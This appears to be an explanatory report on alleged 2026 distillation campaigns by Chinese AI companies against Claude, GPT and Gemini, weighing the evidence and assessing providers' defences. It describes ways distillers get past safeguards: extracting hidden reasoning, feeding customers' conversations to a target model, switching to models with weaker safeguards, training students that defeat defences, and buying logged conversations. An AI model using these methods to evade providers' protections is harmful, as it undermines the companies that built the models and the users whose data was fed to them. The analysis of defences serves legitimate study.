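In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that in the same month, Google said a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress of using disguised methods to copy American models. In a memo covered by ASIS International, the White House then alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale Chinese campaign.

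Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese companies. The table gives its counts of exchanges with Claude beside those from February.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
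| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | – | – |

The number of exchanges differs from the number of training examples. For instance, Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba and Zhipu also allegedly used Claude for research and development, such as building training environments and scoring data.

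Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker needs realistic inputs. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi used conversations from their own customers as inputs to Claude and kept the responses for training. A company with millions of users has a supply of in-distribution prompts that few other attackers could match. Anthropic also says that some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and confidential business data, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot presented Claude's replies to some customers as the work of their own models.

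In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

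At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first noticed in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected.

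### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek had already answered the charge about R1 during peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' models.

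Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but the article includes no reply. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of processors. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. That warning does not address whether any particular company distilled Claude.

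Outsiders cannot easily check the accusations, because the logs belong to the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical data about the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for naming Moonshot.

The agencies' advisory lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of those listed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1, which it released in January 2025.

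Even if every count is right, it is hard to say how much the distillation contributed. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are less than a fifth of the number of examples it took from R1 to train its small student models. That seems too few to explain a leading model's general ability, though *s1* shows that a small, well-chosen set of examples can matter a great deal. The later count of 12.1 million in two weeks is much harder to dismiss as too small.

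SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank study strongly critical of the Chinese companies, describes the counts as unverified allegations by the providers. It also compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains and says that benchmark data alone cannot separate these from the effects of distillation. The American lead grew in 2025 while, according to the agencies, several of the campaigns were under way.

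Some commentators question the complaint itself. Fortune (2026) asks where industry standard practice begins, since AI companies routinely distil models. The Decoder finds it ironic that Google and OpenAI complain of data theft. DeepSeek's experiments with its own model leave little doubt that the copying can work, whether or not it is fair.

### How well the companies' defences work

Besides withholding reasoning, companies train classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it. They also look for coordinated groups of accounts and ban them. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has closed thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week. The joint advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This limits the harm to honest customers only if the suspicions are usually right.

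In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying measure, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. This figure does not measure how much worse a rival's student model has become or how many ordinary answers distillers still collect, and it depends on Anthropic recognising extraction.

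The first few examples matter most, so a large cut in data may cause a much smaller loss of skill. As a rough illustration, a 99% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

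In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. This is a large improvement against the tested attacks, but a real attacker can search for new ones and reuse whatever works.

Academic tests also suggest that defences against distillation can be weaker than they first appear. *The Distillation Game* evaluates defences against students that give more weight to the most useful examples, much as ModelGuard's attackers adapted to altered probabilities. On two sets of mathematics problems, these students recovered substantially more ability than ordinary tests of the same defences had suggested. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break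 After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the student is trained further by reinforcement learning.

The defences also have drawbacks for honest users. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still be up to 1,000 per million, and that customers pay for blocked requests. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and may need to see them to notice that an automated process is going wrong.

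### Learning from other people's conversations

A distiller can train on a model's outputs without querying the model itself. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the users' prompts and Claude's replies.

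Buying conversations turns extraction back into passive learning, because the buyer gets prompts that other people chose, along with the target's answers. Those people mostly wanted the answers for their own purposes, so their queries are honest traffic, and a monitor that lets honest customers use the model has to accept them. Martindale therefore describes bought conversations as a route that remains hard to close, even if companies can stop direct attacks.

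A limit on each customer's queries does not help much either. If an application has 2,000 users who each send 50 requests a day, its operator can log 3 million exchanges in a month. Even if only 1% concern difficult programming problems, that is 30,000 examples a distiller might want. The buyer can pick out the best of them, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with their 59,000.

Because the buyer cannot choose queries, it cannot fill gaps in the data, have the target grade its student's work, or use methods that need particular inputs, such as the algorithm for models of low logit rank. This limitation would be decisive for a function like noisy parity, but it seems to matter much less for the skills that distillers have sought so far, because ordinary problems with good worked answers are enough to teach a capable student.

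Withholding a model's reasoning does affect this trade, since customers cannot pass on reasoning they never received. Anthropic says that summarising Claude's reasoning makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Query monitoring and account bans affect only the use of the service itself. Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off new conversations from those accounts, but buyers keep the ones they already have, and anyone can train a model on conversations that people publish on the web.
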